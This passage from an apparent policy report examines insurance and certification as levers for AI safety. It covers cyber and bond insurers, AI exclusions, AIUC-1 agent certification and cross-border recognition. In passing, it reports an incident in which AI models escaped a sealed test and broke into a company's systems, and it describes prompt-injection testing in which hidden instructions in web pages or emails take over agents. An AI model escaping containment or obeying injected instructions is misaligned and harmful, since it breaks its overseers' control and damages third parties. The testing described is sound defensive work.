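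Few industries would be as easy to insure this way. There were only a few dozen operators, the law made them buy cover, and the pool had no competitor to undercut it. The operators also knew that another serious accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them.

### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance pays for losses from hacking and other computer failures. In the 2010s, insurers sold it quickly and required little more than a completed questionnaire. They might ask whether a company used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, but they often didn't find out which systems it protected or whether staff had set it up properly.

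Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, explain that insurers therefore based most premiums on a client's revenue or industry. A company that spent $200,000 on better security might get no discount, just as a building owner might get none for sprinklers the insurer cannot see. Insurers that asked harder questions also risked losing clients to competitors that did not.

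For a while, cyber insurers could afford to be lenient and cover a few bad clients. In 2017, the loss ratio for US cyber insurance, the share of premiums that goes on claims, was 32.4%, below the 40% to 60% that insurers usually aim for. Then criminals began to lock companies' files and demand larger ransoms. The loss ratio rose to about two thirds in 2020 and 2021, and insurers doubled or tripled many clients' premiums.

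Schwarcz and Wolff date the rise in ransomware claims to 2019, before the COVID-19 pandemic, so the pandemic cannot be the whole explanation. Remote work probably did help the attackers, though. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* attributes the surge mainly to the pandemic, when companies moved staff to remote work without preparing their security, and treats it as a failure to foresee a pandemic.

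Insurers then became stricter, and many now refuse cover to companies without multi-factor authentication or software that detects attacks on individual computers. Some continually scan clients' systems from the internet. Insurers have also challenged false answers on applications. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer. The company had said it used multi-factor authentication to protect its servers, but after a ransomware attack Travelers found that the authentication protected only the firewall. The company agreed to give up the policy.

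By 2022 the loss ratio had fallen to around 45%, but that alone does not show that the new requirements prevented attacks. If an insurer collects twice as much in premiums and pays the same claims, its loss ratio falls from 66% to 33% without any client becoming safer. Insurers had also added exclusions and lowered limits for some losses, which can reduce the claims they pay even if attacks continue at the same rate.

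In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared clients' questionnaires with their claims to see which precautions went with fewer incidents. Companies that automatically applied secure settings to their computers were almost six times less likely to have an incident than others. Companies with multi-factor authentication, the best-known requirement, were only 1.4 times less likely to have one, and only if they used it for all their important systems. As with Britain's Cyber Essentials certificate, careful companies may have had fewer incidents for other reasons too.

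Insurers have been slow to get better evidence partly because of the lawyers they provide to clients. After an attack, these lawyers may discourage investigators from writing down which protections failed, in case the victims' lawyers obtain the report. The client then learns less about how to prevent the next attack, and the insurer loses data it needs to set requirements. Laws that make companies report breaches have helped, because they make incidents harder to hide and so give companies more reason to prevent them.

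Insurance may also encourage attackers. *Third Party Moral Hazard* (2019) examines how insurance can tempt outsiders to extract money from policyholders, as when kidnappers expect an insurer to pay the ransom. A hacker who finds a company's cyber insurance policy on its server knows roughly how much to demand.

### Bond insurers before 2008

Bond insurers promise to pay investors if a borrower does not. Ambac and MBIA, the two largest, started in the 1970s by insuring the bonds of US cities and states, which rarely default. Rating agencies gave both companies their top rating, AAA, and any bond the companies guaranteed received the same rating. A town could borrow more cheaply with a guarantee, and the insurer had a reason to examine the town's finances before providing one.

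From the 1990s they also guaranteed complex securities built from mortgages, which helped spread the risk they were supposed to check. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* quotes an OECD report's finding that the guarantees made these securities more attractive to investors around the world. An investor who saw an AAA guarantee had less reason to examine the mortgages.

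The insurers held only around $1 of capital for every $100 they guaranteed, so losses of 1% would have wiped it out. That was a reasonable risk for bonds issued by thousands of separate towns, but not for bonds backed by mortgages, because house prices fell across the country at once. Ambac and MBIA lost their AAA ratings in 2008, and the bonds they had guaranteed lost the benefit of those ratings. Ambac filed for bankruptcy in 2010.

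These insurers had good reason to be careful because they would bear the losses, but they collected fees immediately and expected any losses to come years later, if at all. Managers who turned business away would have reported lower profits in the meantime. The insurers also relied on much the same models and ratings as the banks that created the securities, so their approval added less independent judgement than investors supposed.

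### Ship insurers and the Russian oil price cap

Governments have also tried to enforce their own policies through insurers. A tanker needs insurance against oil spills and collisions to enter most major ports. Most of the world's large ships get it from the 12 mutual insurers in the International Group of P&I Clubs, many of which are based in Britain or elsewhere in Europe.

In 2012 the United States and the European Union cut off this insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil, and Iran's exports fell sharply. CSIS presents this as proof of the power of insurance. The insurance cutoff was certainly important, but the EU also stopped buying Iranian oil that year, and US sanctions made it hard for other countries to pay for it. Japan's government kept some shipments going by insuring the tankers itself.

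The G7, the EU and Australia tried a milder condition on Russia after it invaded Ukraine. From 5 December 2022, Western companies could insure, finance or transport Russian crude only if the buyer paid no more than $60 a barrel. The aim was to reduce Russia's income without taking its oil off the world market.

Insurers could not easily check the price because they were not party to the sale. They mostly relied on shipowners' attestations that the cargo complied, and the rules protected insurers that accepted these in good faith. A trader could write $60 on the contract and collect the rest of the actual price by overcharging for freight.

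Russia and its customers also had an alternative in what became known as the shadow fleet, hundreds of old tankers acquired by buyers with hidden identities. Suppose the market price is $70 a barrel and a tanker holds 700,000 barrels. Selling within the $60 cap would give up $7 million on every voyage, so an old tanker bought for $35 million would pay for itself in five voyages, excluding running costs. Russian companies insured some of these ships, and others carried papers from insurers that might never pay. Norwegian authorities took action against one company, Ro Marine, that had issued certificates without a licence to sell insurance.

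The International Group told a British parliamentary committee in 2024 that about 800 tankers had left its clubs because of the cap, and that the cap looked increasingly unenforceable. The cap did make Russia spend money on ships, and it helped buyers bargain for a discount. But many of the tankers that left were old, and their owners had given up insurers that inspected ships and could pay for a large spill. A coastal country might now have to pay to clean up after a shadow tanker, so the condition made that risk worse.

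Governments have since added penalties that do not depend on Western insurers. They have sanctioned individual tankers, which discourages ports and buyers from dealing with them, and in January 2025 the United States also sanctioned two large Russian insurers.

### The Net-Zero Insurance Alliance

The simplest way to stop clients from leaving a strict insurer is for all insurers to set the same condition. In July 2021 eight large insurers and reinsurers, including AXA, Allianz and Swiss Re, founded the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance with United Nations support. Members promised to bring the greenhouse gas emissions associated with their insurance business to net zero by 2050. The alliance grew to about 30 members, and in January 2023 it published a common method for setting interim targets.

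Munich Re left that March, saying membership exposed it to serious antitrust risk. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree on prices or on whom they will serve. In May, 23 Republican state attorneys general wrote to the members, questioning whether their joint targets were legal and asking for documents. Most of the largest members left within weeks. The alliance dropped its requirement that members set targets, but by summer only about a dozen members remained. It closed in April 2024.

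The threat of an expensive lawsuit was enough to make insurers leave the alliance, especially European insurers with large American businesses, though no court ruled that the alliance had broken the law. Many of those that left kept their own climate targets, which carried much less legal risk because each company had set them alone.

American insurers have had unusual freedom to cooperate. Fire insurers once set rates together through regional bureaus, which limited the competition that might have undermined their safety standards. In 1944 the Supreme Court held that federal antitrust law applied to insurers. Congress then passed the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, which exempts much of the insurance business from that law where states regulate it. The exemption does not cover boycotts, coercion or intimidation, and states can still apply their own antitrust laws.

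In *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. v. California* (1993), several states accused insurers and reinsurers of conspiring to reduce the liability cover available to businesses, including cover for pollution. The Supreme Court held that insurers do not commit a boycott merely by agreeing on the terms of a policy and refusing to sell it on any others. They may be committing one if they also refuse unrelated business to force others to accept those terms.

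Insurers that want a common safety standard can therefore pool accident data, pay for research, or support an independent body that writes the standard, as fire insurers did. These options are safer than agreeing to turn clients away, because each insurer still decides for itself whether to require the standard. But a client that objects to the standard may still find an insurer that doesn't require it, unless the law makes it compulsory or insurers expect to lose money by ignoring it.

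## Insurance for AI

Insurers could require companies to meet an AI safety standard, much as some require sprinklers, but in late 2026 few do. Most companies have not bought a policy written for AI, and many have lost the AI cover their older policies gave them, as Hinton reported in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (2026). Hinton's main source, Erin Kenneally, runs a company that sells insurers evidence about AI risks, so she has a commercial interest in the problem. But insurers' filings with US regulators also support Hinton's account.

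### Silent, excluded or covered

Suppose a furniture shop's chatbot tells a customer to hang a heavy shelf with the wrong screws. The shelf falls and injures her, and she sues the shop for $200,000. Who pays depends on how the shop's insurance policy deals with AI.

Many policies do not mention AI but may still cover harm it causes, which insurers call "silent" cover. If a shop's chatbot caused an injury to a customer, the shop's general liability insurer would probably have to pay, because the policy covers injuries to customers and makes no exception for chatbots. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, write that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents is silent, so nobody has priced it. But clients cannot rely on silent cover. CSIS cites a Delaware judge's ruling in February 2026 that more than 20 insurers had no duty to defend Meta against thousands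 of claims over social media addiction.

If the policy excludes AI, the shop must pay the $200,000 itself. If it expressly covers AI mistakes, the insurer pays up to a limit, and it could have insisted on testing the chatbot before selling the policy.

Silent cover gives the shop the least reason to be careful, because the insurer bears the loss but has asked no questions. An exclusion makes the shop bear its own losses, so a shop that can afford them has a good reason to test its chatbot. A shop that could never pay $200,000 may take the risk. An exclusion also applies equally to shops that test everything and shops that test nothing, so it does not reward following a standard. Express cover can, if the insurer charges careful clients less or refuses careless ones.

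Some British insurers are adding explicit AI cover to their main business policies, while American insurers concentrate on exclusions, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*. The law firm Ropes & Gray says specialist insurers, particularly at Lloyd's of London, often still decline to cover language models because they consider the models too unpredictable to price.

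### The standard American exclusions

Most American general liability insurers base their policies on standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026, ISO made available three generative AI exclusions that insurers can add to their policies. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) gives Verisk's description of them.

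The broadest, CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" arising out of generative AI. The last category includes harms such as libel. CG 40 48 excludes only that category, so a shop with this version would still be covered for the falling shelf, but not for a chatbot that libelled a competitor. CG 35 08 applies to the separate cover that some companies buy for products they have sold and work they have finished, and it excludes bodily injury and property damage.

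Insurers have quickly filed forms that exclude AI. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Trades Coverage, which sells insurance, counted 4,078 state-level records of AI exclusions by 31 July 2026, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were already in force. CSIS cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests to exclude AI.

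These figures count the filings that let insurers use an exclusion, not the clients who have lost cover. An insurer that files in 40 states can produce 40 records without adding the exclusion to a single policy. AIG, for example, filed for an exclusion but said it had no current plans to use it. The headline of Rosanes's *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (2026) therefore overstates the article's evidence, which is the same count of filings. Jergler quotes a lawyer, Alana McMullin, who expects nobody will know how widely insurers use the exclusions until clients renew their policies.

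When insurers removed hacking from general liability policies, clients could already buy separate cyber insurance. Rosanes reports that no state-approved policy yet replaces the cover that the AI exclusions remove. Companies can buy specialist AI policies, but these have much lower limits than large companies are used to.

### Disputes over the wording

CG 40 47 defines generative AI broadly, as a machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data and can create content or responses (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). A chatbot clearly qualifies, and a program that scores loan applications might too if a court decided that a score was a "response".

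The words "arising out of" could cause even more trouble. Suppose a builder uses AI to work out how many bolts a balcony needs, and the balcony collapses because a worker fitted the bolts badly. The insurer could argue that the claim arose out of AI, since AI calculated the number of bolts. The builder would reply that the number was right and the worker was at fault. US courts often read "arising out of" broadly, but they tend to read exclusions narrowly and to make the insurer prove that one applies.

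Some insurers have written their own, broader wording. W.R. Berkley's excludes claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover because the victim's lawyer mentioned AI in the complaint, even if AI played no part in the injury. A lawyer may therefore leave AI out, because an uninsured defendant may be unable to pay. That would help the victim, but it would also hide the cause of the accident from anyone counting AI failures. Policyholder Pulse, a blog on insurance law, notes that nobody yet knows how courts will treat exclusions that would make some clients' cover illusory.

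An insurance policy that defines a "user" as an employee or contractor may not cover damage by a company's own AI agent. CSIS reports that companies' security chiefs have been advised to check the definition in their policies. In July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its models had escaped from a sealed test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ISO was already drafting exclusions for agents when the incident became public.

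### What companies can buy

The specialist policies fall into two main groups. A performance guarantee pays when an AI system works less well than the insurer and client agreed. Suppose a lender's AI system screens 50,000 mortgage applications a year, and the policy pays $400 for every error above a rate of 2%. If the system gets 3% wrong, it has made 500 more errors than agreed, and the insurer pays $200,000 without anyone having to sue. Liability cover instead pays when someone else makes a claim against the client.

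CSIS describes the main products on sale:

| Seller | What it covers | Highest known limit per client |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | Performance below an agreed level | Not known |
| Armilla | Poor performance, false outputs and breaches of regulations | $25 million |
| Testudo | Lawsuits over a company's use of generative AI | Not known |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company | Failures of AI agents | $50 million |
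| AXA XL | Tampering with training data, misuse of others' content and breaches of the EU's AI Act | Not known |

Munich Re has sold aiSure since 2018. Testudo began selling its policy in January 2026, and in June the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its existing products.

A performance guarantee is well suited to a safety condition because the insurer must measure the system before writing the policy. But it works only for errors that people can count and price, and a lender may care more about its system's speed than its fairness to applicants.

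The AXA XL policy covers only companies that develop or run their own generative models, not those that use someone else's, such as ChatGPT. An insurer can learn far more about a model from a client that controls it. The furniture shop needs insurance at least as much, because its supplier has probably capped its own liability. Under OpenAI's standard business terms, a customer can generally recover no more than it paid OpenAI in the previous 12 months, although OpenAI separately protects customers against intellectual property claims. If the shop paid $3,000 in that period, it would have to cover the other $197,000 itself.

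### AIUC-1

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) sells insurance for AI agents to companies that hold a certificate under its safety standard, AIUC-1. Its founders include Rune Kvist, an early Anthropic employee, and Rajiv Dattani, former chief operating officer of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, according to Fortune (2025).

The standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and harm to society. For example, a company must have independent third parties check its agent for hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) at least every three months. The part on society requires safeguards against cyberattacks, misuse and threats to national security, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

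To get a certificate, a company chooses which agents to submit, typically starting with the riskiest. It fixes any gaps, and AIUC then attacks each agent with test scenarios. In a prompt injection, for example, the tester hides instructions in a web page or email to see whether the agent will obey them. Finally, an auditor chosen by the company reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard. Auditors include Schellman and Sensiba, though Sensiba's accreditation is provisional. The certificate lasts a year, with new tests at least every quarter.

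The results also affect the insurance. Safer agents get better terms, and companies with riskier agents must fix the problems before they can buy a policy, according to *Why You Should Join The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*, a profile in the newsletter Why You Should Join.

In February 2026 ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents for tasks such as customer support, announced an insurance policy based on its AIUC-1 certificate. Certification involved more than 5,000 simulated attacks, and the policy's cover includes hallucinations, unauthorised actions and data leaks, according to AI News. CFO Dive reports that an agent from the accounting firm KPMG went through more than 900 tests, which found no critical or major weaknesses. Lovable and Cursor, which make AI coding tools, also have certificates.

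Even if an agent passes all 5,000 tests, its true failure rate in similar situations could plausibly be as high as 0.06%. At that rate, an agent that handled a million such calls a year would fail about 600 times. After 900 tests without a failure, the plausible maximum is about 0.33%, or more than 3,000 failures a year. The actual number may be much lower because ordinary customers are easier to deal with than testers, but attackers will invent tricks that the testers did not try.

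Part of AIUC-1's appeal probably comes from reassuring customers rather than from insurance. ElevenLabs' co-founder, Mati Staniszewski, presented the certificate as a way to help companies deploy ElevenLabs' agents with confidence, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. A company with nervous customers may therefore want the certificate even if it never makes a claim. In October 2026 the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, announced an assurance certification with AIUC, according to Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026). This could make such certificates more familiar to buyers.

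There appears to be no public evidence that certified agents cause fewer losses. AIUC and its clients have publicised the number of tests, but researchers would need to compare claims from similar agents with and without certificates. If 2% of uncertified agents led to a claim each year and certification halved that, researchers would need to follow about 2,300 agents in each group for a year to have a good chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to account for careful companies being more likely to seek certification, as with Britain's Cyber Essentials.

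### A standard-setter that sells insurance

AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. If a client fails the tests, AIUC may lose both the certification business and the sale of a policy. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* reports that a security expert compared this arrangement to credit ratings, where the company that issues a bond pays for its rating.

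AIUC markets the standard and the insurance as separate products, but argues that they should be connected because insurance improves everyone's incentives. Dattani's interviewers highlight this point in GRC Engineer's *AIUC-1* (2026). Unlike an ordinary certifier, which has already collected its fee, an insurer that certifies a dangerous agent will have to pay when the agent causes harm.

This would be a good answer if AIUC paid the claims. But according to Mindgard, AIUC designs and prices the policies for a commission, while a partner insurer appears to be liable for the claims. On a hypothetical policy with a $500,000 premium, a $50 million limit and a 15% commission, AIUC would earn $75,000 from the sale, while its partner could owe up to $50 million in claims. AIUC may also earn a bonus if claims are low, which would give it some stake in the result. A partner that lost money would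 eventually stop working with AIUC, but that could take years, as it did with the bond insurers before 2008.

Schellman describes itself as an independent assessor that does not sell advice to the companies it audits. That removes one conflict of interest, but the client still chooses the auditor and can choose a more lenient one the following year. The partner insurer could reduce this problem by picking the auditor itself or hiring someone else to repeat a sample of AIUC's tests. AIUC could also publish claims figures once it has enough clients.

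### Little history and fast change

Insurers normally set prices from past claims. They can use decades of records to estimate the cost of a typical warehouse fire, but AI has no typical claim. CSIS lists losses ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, for false information from Air Canada's chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, found that generative AI fails outright three of nine standard tests of whether a risk is insurable, including those on the largest possible loss and on how much insurers can find out about their clients.

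Insurers often don't know whether a client uses AI. Trout and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their clients managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Existing cyber questionnaires may not help much, since standard cyber controls would have made no difference in 92% of AI incidents, according to Kenneally.

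Even good records would soon be out of date. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of task that an agent can complete on its own doubles about every four months. At that rate, it would double nine times in the three years an insurer might spend collecting claims, so agents would be handling tasks about 500 times as long. An insurer would learn little about an agent that runs a company's accounts from claims involving a chatbot that answers questions.

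Trout and colleagues propose that insurers use tests of current systems as a partial substitute for data on past claims, much as cyber insurers can pay hackers to look for weaknesses. This makes a safety standard more valuable to insurers, because the standard can specify the tests. But insurers can use test scores to set premiums only if they know how scores relate to losses, and they still need some claims data to learn that.

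### A thousand clients of one model

Insurance works because most clients don't have an accident in the same year. Suppose two insurers each have 1,000 clients, and every client has a 1% chance each year of making a $1 million claim. The first insurer's clients have accidents independently. The second insurer's clients all use the same AI model and make a claim only if that model has a serious fault.

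| | Independent clients | Clients of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Typical year | About 10 claims | No claims |
| Chance of claims above $20 million | Less than 0.2% | 1% |
| Claims in a one-in-100 year | About $18 million | $1 billion |

Each insurer might collect $15 million a year in premiums. With another $5 million in reserve, the insurer with independent clients can pay its claims in more than 99.8% of years. The other insurer would need 67 years of premiums to pay for one bad year. It would have an 82% chance of going 20 years without a claim, so its managers could easily conclude that the business was safe.

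The example is extreme, because a fault would rarely harm every client and some clients would make mistakes of their own. But even a fault that harmed one client in ten would leave the insurer facing $100 million in claims at once. Choosing clients that use different models gives limited protection, because three developers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, as Trout and colleagues report. If the 1,000 clients were divided equally among three models, a failure of one would cost the insurer about $333 million, and the chance of at least one failure would rise to about 3% a year.

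An insurer can limit how many of its clients depend on one model, or require them to have a backup. Trout and colleagues also recommend that, for now, insurers exclude losses from failures at the model's developer. The furniture shop would then be covered if it gave its chatbot the wrong product manual, but not if the underlying model had a fault. Excluding these losses may keep the insurer solvent, but then the insurer has no financial interest in whether the model itself is safe.

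### Harm larger than any policy

Frontier developers buy some insurance, but not nearly enough for the largest claims. CSIS cites reports that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay its $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. Both companies have reportedly considered setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. A captive can help a company save for future claims, but it is very unlikely to refuse to insure its owner.

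The gap is far wider for a catastrophe. Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of helping to cause $1 trillion of harm, and a $50 million safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard would prevent an expected $500 million of harm a year, ten times its cost. An insurer with a $300 million policy would save only $150,000, so it would not offer a discount large enough to matter. A developer with $50 billion in assets would save about $25 million by reducing its chance of bankruptcy, which is less than the safeguard costs, so neither would have enough financial reason to pay for it.

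The developer's incentive is weaker still if victims would struggle to prove that its model caused the harm. And if a catastrophe killed much of the population, there might be no working courts or insurers left to compensate anyone.

Insurers could also make a smaller disaster worse by suddenly withdrawing cover. Trout and colleagues warn that, in that case, an AI accident with $100 billion in direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the loss of terrorism insurance delayed construction and grounded aircraft.

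### Compulsory insurance

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, wants governments to make AI companies carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators must. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* favours compulsory insurance over letting developers choose their own safety auditors, because insurers would risk their own capital on their judgements.

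The government would have to decide how much cover to require. Developers could probably buy $300 million of cover easily, but insurers who could lose no more than that would have little reason to worry about a trillion-dollar disaster. If the law required $10 billion, developers might be able to afford the premium but not find insurers willing to commit that much to a single client. At a 1% annual chance of a total loss, the premium would be somewhat more than $100 million, which Anthropic could have afforded on its revenue of $14 billion early in 2026. Until insurers were willing to sell that much cover, the law would in effect ban frontier development. Some legislators might want a ban, but they shouldn't impose one by accident.

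### Pools and government backing

Trout and colleagues suggest that frontier developers could form a mutual insurer, as mill owners and nuclear operators did. They also suggest catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens.

CSIS describes a way to combine private insurance with an industry-funded pool. Insurers would cover roughly the first $500 million of damage, the pool would cover the next tens of billions, and the government would cover the rest. If the pool could pay $30 billion and a model caused $100 billion of damage, insurers would pay $0.5 billion, the pool $30 billion, and the government the remaining $69.5 billion.

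If six developers shared the pool's costs equally, each would owe $5 billion after a competitor's accident. That would give them a strong reason to inspect one another, although nuclear operators in a similar position did little of this until Three Mile Island. AI developers also have more trade secrets to protect than power companies. If they jointly refused to admit a careless competitor, they might face the kind of antitrust threat that ended the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance.

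CSIS also points out that a reactor accident happens at one known site, while a faulty AI model could harm thousands of businesses in different places over several months. The law would have to define which losses belonged to the same event. Unclear wording can lead to expensive disputes. After the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought for years over whether an act-of-war exclusion applied to about $1.4 billion of losses.

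Governments can support AI insurance without attaching safety conditions. In March 2026 four Chinese agencies issued guidelines that made AI a priority for specialised insurance and called for a national system of reserves. According to CSIS, the main purpose of the guidelines is to speed up the use of new technology.

### Four proposals from CSIS

CSIS recommends that Congress prepare such a backstop but wait for better data before setting the amounts. Its other three proposals are meant to help a private market develop.

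The cheapest proposal is a database of AI incidents at NIST. Companies would report routine failures voluntarily and anonymously, as pilots report near misses, but the law would require them to report severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. Schwarcz and Wolff, who doubt that insurers will regulate AI well, also want mandatory data collection. CSIS argues that companies can share AI incidents more safely than software flaws, because news that a chatbot invented a medical code does not help an attacker. However, attackers might learn from a report explaining how someone used hidden text in an email to take control of an agent. The data would also go out of date quickly, so the database may be more useful for learning how agents fail than for calculating premiums.

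CSIS also wants the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which brings together state regulators, to convene a working group with federal officials. The group would advise on how broad exclusions should be and identify the losses that companies cannot insure. It would also set a deadline for insurers to state whether each type of policy covers AI. Lloyd's began requiring similar statements about cyber risks in 2019. CSIS accepts that a deadline would lead to some new exclusions, but businesses would at least know before a loss whether their policies covered AI.

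Finally, CSIS proposes that governments license private bodies to verify AI systems against agreed standards, so that insurers could rely on their findings. Connecticut plans to license up to five in a pilot from July 2027. Fathom, the non-profit that developed this idea, paid for CSIS's research. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, objects that developers would choose and pay their verifiers. CSIS replies that verifiers would need a public licence and that state bills forbid their staff to own shares in the companies they check. As with Hadfield and Clark's private regulators, much would depend on whether the government was willing to revoke licences.

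Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two insurance law scholars, think fears that AI is uninsurable will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They note that existing policies pay some AI claims, and they expect a specialist market to grow as cyber insurance did. The products launched in 2025 and 2026 without government help support their view, though the low coverage limits show that the market still needs to grow considerably.

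CSIS replies that better information would speed up this growth, and that if Abraham and Sharkey are right, the federal backstop would never pay out and so would cost nothing. But a guarantee can have an expected cost even if nobody ever claims on it. If there were a one-in-1,000 chance each year that the government would have to pay the $69.5 billion in the earlier example, the expected cost would be $69.5 million a year. Developers that got the guarantee free would also have less reason to prevent the accident. The government could charge them for it, with higher fees for those with weaker safeguards.

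## Recognition of certificates, tests and standards across borders

A company that sells in several countries may have to prove to each of them that its product is safe. Recognition reduces that work because one country accepts a test, certificate or rule from elsewhere. If a government grants recognition only to those who follow a standard, companies that want to sell there have a reason to follow it.

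Suppose a Korean company makes software that looks for tumours in chest X-rays, and wants to sell it in Brazil. People use the word "recognition" for four different things that Brazil could do:

1. **Accept test data.** Brazil's regulator trusts the Korean laboratory's results but decides for itself whether the software is good enough.
2. **Accept certificates.** The regulator also accepts a Korean certifier's conclusion that the software passed.
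3. **Treat rules as equivalent.** Brazil judges Korea's regulation to be as good as its own and admits whatever Korea has approved.
4. **Give a voluntary standard weight in law.** A Brazilian law treats a company that follows, say, an ISO standard as having met a legal duty. No Korean authority needs to be involved.

### From the laboratory to the international agreement

A regulator in Brazil can't easily tell whether a laboratory in Seoul is competent, so it relies on a chain of checks. The laboratory tests the software. A certifier compares the results with a standard and issues a certificate. An accreditation body, usually one per country, confirms that the laboratory and the certifier are competent. Accreditation bodies review one another under agreements set up by the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation for laboratories and the International Accreditation Forum for certifiers.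 If Korea's accreditation body approved careless certifiers, the others could suspend it, and certificates issued under its accreditation would lose much of their value abroad.

The people at the top of this chain check whether the body below them follows proper procedures, but they never see the X-ray software. The agreements bind accreditation bodies, not governments, so Brazil's regulator can still insist on a new test unless Brazilian law or a treaty prevents this.

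For AI, the chain of accreditation and certification exists mainly for management systems. ISO and IEC published requirements in 2025 for the bodies that audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001, and India has adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a national standard, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). A certifier can operate without accreditation, so a customer abroad should check who, if anyone, accredited it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which rates countries on AI governance, counts recognition of certification as part of cross-border cooperation, alongside joint investigations and enforcement against foreign providers.

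### Chemical tests that count in many countries

In the 1970s, US inspectors found that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, which had tested many of the chemicals on the American market, had falsified results. The United States responded with rules called Good Laboratory Practice, which cover how a laboratory plans and records a study and stores the evidence. The OECD adopted its own version in 1981, together with a system called Mutual Acceptance of Data.

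Under this system, if a laboratory in one member country tests a chemical using the OECD's test methods and Good Laboratory Practice, every other member must accept the data. Seven countries outside the OECD, including Brazil and India, had fully joined by 2020, according to APEC's *OECD Mutual Acceptance of Data for Chemicals*. Governments inspect the laboratories. Governments can still draw different conclusions from the same study, so one can ban a pesticide that another allows.

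The OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* estimates that the organisation's chemicals programme saves governments and industry about €309 million a year after costs, mostly by avoiding repeat tests. About two thirds of the savings come from pesticides. Companies bring out around 11 new pesticides a year, each of which costs €21.5 million to test and is sold in 3.5 regions on average. Testing them all once costs €236.5 million. The OECD assumes that without the programme, each of the other 2.5 regions would reject 35% of the data and require those tests again. Avoiding these repeat tests saves €206.9 million a year.

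The 35% rejection rate comes from an industry survey. The OECD considers it cautious, since countries would be unlikely to accept as much as 65% of data from unfamiliar methods. But the estimated saving depends heavily on this rate. If regions would reject only 10%, the saving on pesticides would fall to about €59 million.

Even so, the OECD's figures imply a saving of almost €19 million per pesticide. If following the laboratory rules accounted for a tenth of the testing bill, about €2 million, a manufacturer would still be far better off choosing a laboratory that followed them, because a study from any other laboratory might be accepted in only one country.

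### Why the Common Criteria arrangement narrowed

Governments found it harder to accept one another's certificates for secure computer products. The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating products such as firewalls and smart cards. Their seven assurance levels describe how deeply evaluators examine a product, not how secure it is. At the lowest level, evaluators mainly check that the product works as its maker describes. By level 4 they also look at source code, and level 7 requires mathematical proof that the design is correct.

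From 2000, members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement accepted one another's certificates up to level 4. In 2014 they cut this to level 2, except for products tested against detailed requirements that governments and industry had written together.

One reason was that certificates at the same level could mean different things. A manufacturer could write its own list of security claims, so two firewalls might both reach level 4 after evaluators had tested them against different threats. Deeper evaluation relied more on the evaluator's judgement, which varied between laboratories and countries. It was also slow and expensive, and a product could be out of date by the time it had a certificate. The United States had already begun to replace high assurance levels with fixed requirements for each type of product, so that different laboratories could repeat the same tests and compare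 the results.

Some European countries continued to accept higher-level certificates from one another, especially for smart cards. A few specialised laboratories did the testing, and the national authorities knew them well. Mutual recognition is easier still for electrical equipment. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) reports that the International Electrotechnical Commission has its certifiers review one another and forbids countries to repeat the certifiers' tests.

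A test of whether an AI model can help someone build a biological weapon is more like a level 6 evaluation than a test of a kettle, because the result depends heavily on how skilled the testers are and how long they spend trying. A government that relied on another's result would want to know both.

### Rating another country's aviation regulator

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets minimum safety standards for flying but can't punish a country that ignores them. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can, and since 1992 it has assessed whether foreign aviation authorities meet ICAO's standards. If an authority passes, its country is in Category 1 and the country's airlines can apply to start flights to the United States. If it fails, the country is in Category 2. Its airlines can keep their existing US flights but can't add any, and US airlines can't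 start selling seats on those airlines' flights under a US flight number.

The early assessments found deficiencies in two thirds of the authorities. By 2022, 90% of rated countries were in Category 1. In a policy statement in the Federal Register (2022), the FAA presented this as evidence that the programme works.

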